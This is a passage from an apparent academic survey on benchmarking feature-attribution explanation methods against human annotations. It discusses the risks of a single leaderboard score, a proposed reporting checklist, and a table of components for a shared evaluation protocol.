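The second part of the claim is much less certain. None of these works measures how fast attribution methods improve with and without a shared benchmark. Text offers a rough test, since it has had ERASER for years. In 2024, Herrewijnen and colleagues still found that annotation instructions varied greatly, and in 2026 Sarpong and Commey describe methods that do well on other metrics but often miss the words people mark. ERASER may have standardised too little to make a difference, or the main obstacle may be something else, such as disagreement about what an attribution should measure. GLUE is a weak precedent because its tasks have labels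 that most people accept as correct.

### The case against a single standard

Researchers might choose the wrong standard if they fixed one now. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) audits explanations based on Shapley values in high-stakes settings, using 3,735 instances of people working with an AI system. The common metrics did not match how well people's decisions turned out. According to the paper, these metrics may favour explanations that lead people to accept the AI's answer without improving their decisions. Nguyen et al. and Colin et al. had already found that standard scores were poor predictors of whether a map helps people. A leaderboard built on those scores would encourage researchers to develop maps that may not be useful.

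A standard based on human annotations would also reward imitation. In DeYoung and colleagues' experiments, a model that selects its own rationales had a token F1 of 0.38 on e-SNLI when they trained it only on labels, and 0.69 when they also trained it on human rationales. Its performance on the labels barely changed. Imitation is harmless for such a model because it predicts from the selected words alone. But when a separate method explains an existing classifier, training that method to match human annotations may change its maps without changing what the classifier uses.

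Some researchers want attributions to match human annotations more closely. Ji and colleagues present GTX as a target for "re-aligning explainable models with human explanations". This goal makes sense if developers change the model so that it uses better evidence, but not if they change only the attribution method.

Dembinsky and colleagues raise a related concern about explanation methods that optimise a metric while generating an explanation. They cite Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The same reasoning applies to a leaderboard, even if no method optimises its score directly, because researchers will keep and publish the variants that score well.

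These are good arguments against a single score, but weaker ones against shared data and procedures. If a benchmark reported several measures separately, readers could see that a method that only reproduces human explanations would score well on agreement with people and badly on faithfulness to the model.

Sarpong and Commey propose standard reporting instead of a standard score. Their checklist has ten items in three blocks:

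- The question: the model and the output under explanation, what counts as a feature, and the baseline.
- The method: what it means for a feature to be absent, how the method samples or integrates, which mathematical guarantees it has, and how precise the calculation is.
- The evidence: whether the map changes when someone randomises the model or data, at least one faithfulness and one stability score, and the known weaknesses that apply.

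The second item also covers whether scores are signed, rescaled or thresholded, which would explain many of the conflicts between scores. The checklist is short enough to use, as Sarpong and Commey's example for an image classifier fits in a paragraph, even with details such as a blurred photograph as the baseline and 200 integration steps. They offer the checklist as a proposal. No item covers human annotations, so a paper could complete the whole checklist without stating who marked the evidence or what the instructions were.

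*Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* would go further and have leaderboards penalise models whose stability scores vary between attribution methods. For each model, it calculates the variance:

variance = average over methods of (stability score under that method − average score)²

Reporting this number would be useful, but penalizing models based on it is harder to justify. Methods with different assumptions need not agree, and a model's penalty would depend partly on which methods the benchmark included.

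### What a shared protocol would have to specify

No existing benchmark covers everything that a comparison with human annotations needs, but researchers have already proposed or tried most of the parts.

| Part | What the protocol would fix | Who proposed or tried it |
|---|---|---|
| Question | The exact instructions, any foil, and whether the marks must be comprehensive | Wiegreffe and Marasović |
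| Annotators | Screening, training, and a limit on how much one person contributes | Chiang and Lee; Wiegreffe and Marasović |
| Individual marks | Each person's marks, before anyone combines them | Mathew and colleagues, in HateXplain |
| Human ceiling | How well other people's marks predict those of a person left out | Kümmerer and colleagues, for gaze |
| Scoring rule | Signs, thresholds, and both soft and hard scores | Karagoz and colleagues; Sarpong and Commey |
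| Random baseline | The score of a random map on the same data | DeYoung and colleagues |
| Hidden test data | Marks that developers cannot see | DeYoung and colleagues, as a plan |
| Models | Trained models that everyone explains | Agarwal and colleagues |
| Faithfulness | A separate test with planted features | Zhou and colleagues |

The question put to annotators has to be settled first because it determines what the other parts mean. A human ceiling for "mark the most important words" can't be used to judge a method that tries to find all the evidence. Information gain could be the scoring rule if the protocol also fixed how to turn attribution scores into probabilities. Otherwise, overlap at several thresholds would be easier to interpret.

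DFKI's summary of existing practice adds the option of scoring only predictions that are correct and confident. This excludes cases where the model plainly missed the evidence. But it assumes that an accurate model uses the intended evidence, an assumption DFKI describes as central to all such comparisons. The husky classifier could pass this filter on every wolf in the snow while using the snow as its evidence. The rule also excludes the model's mistakes, which are often what people most want explained.

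The faithfulness test therefore has to use evidence that does not come from annotators. For text, Sarpong and Commey recommend a procedure by Bastings and colleagues, who insert particular words into the training data as shortcuts, confirm that the trained model uses them, and check whether attribution methods rank those words near the top. A benchmark could report this result alongside each method's agreement with people, without averaging the two, so that readers can easily spot a method that agrees closely with people but misses the shortcuts.

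Hidden test data would stop developers from tuning a method to the test annotations, but they could still learn the habits of the people who annotated the public data. Different people should therefore annotate the hidden texts. At the rates DeYoung and colleagues paid, hiring them would be cheap for film reviews but expensive for medical articles.
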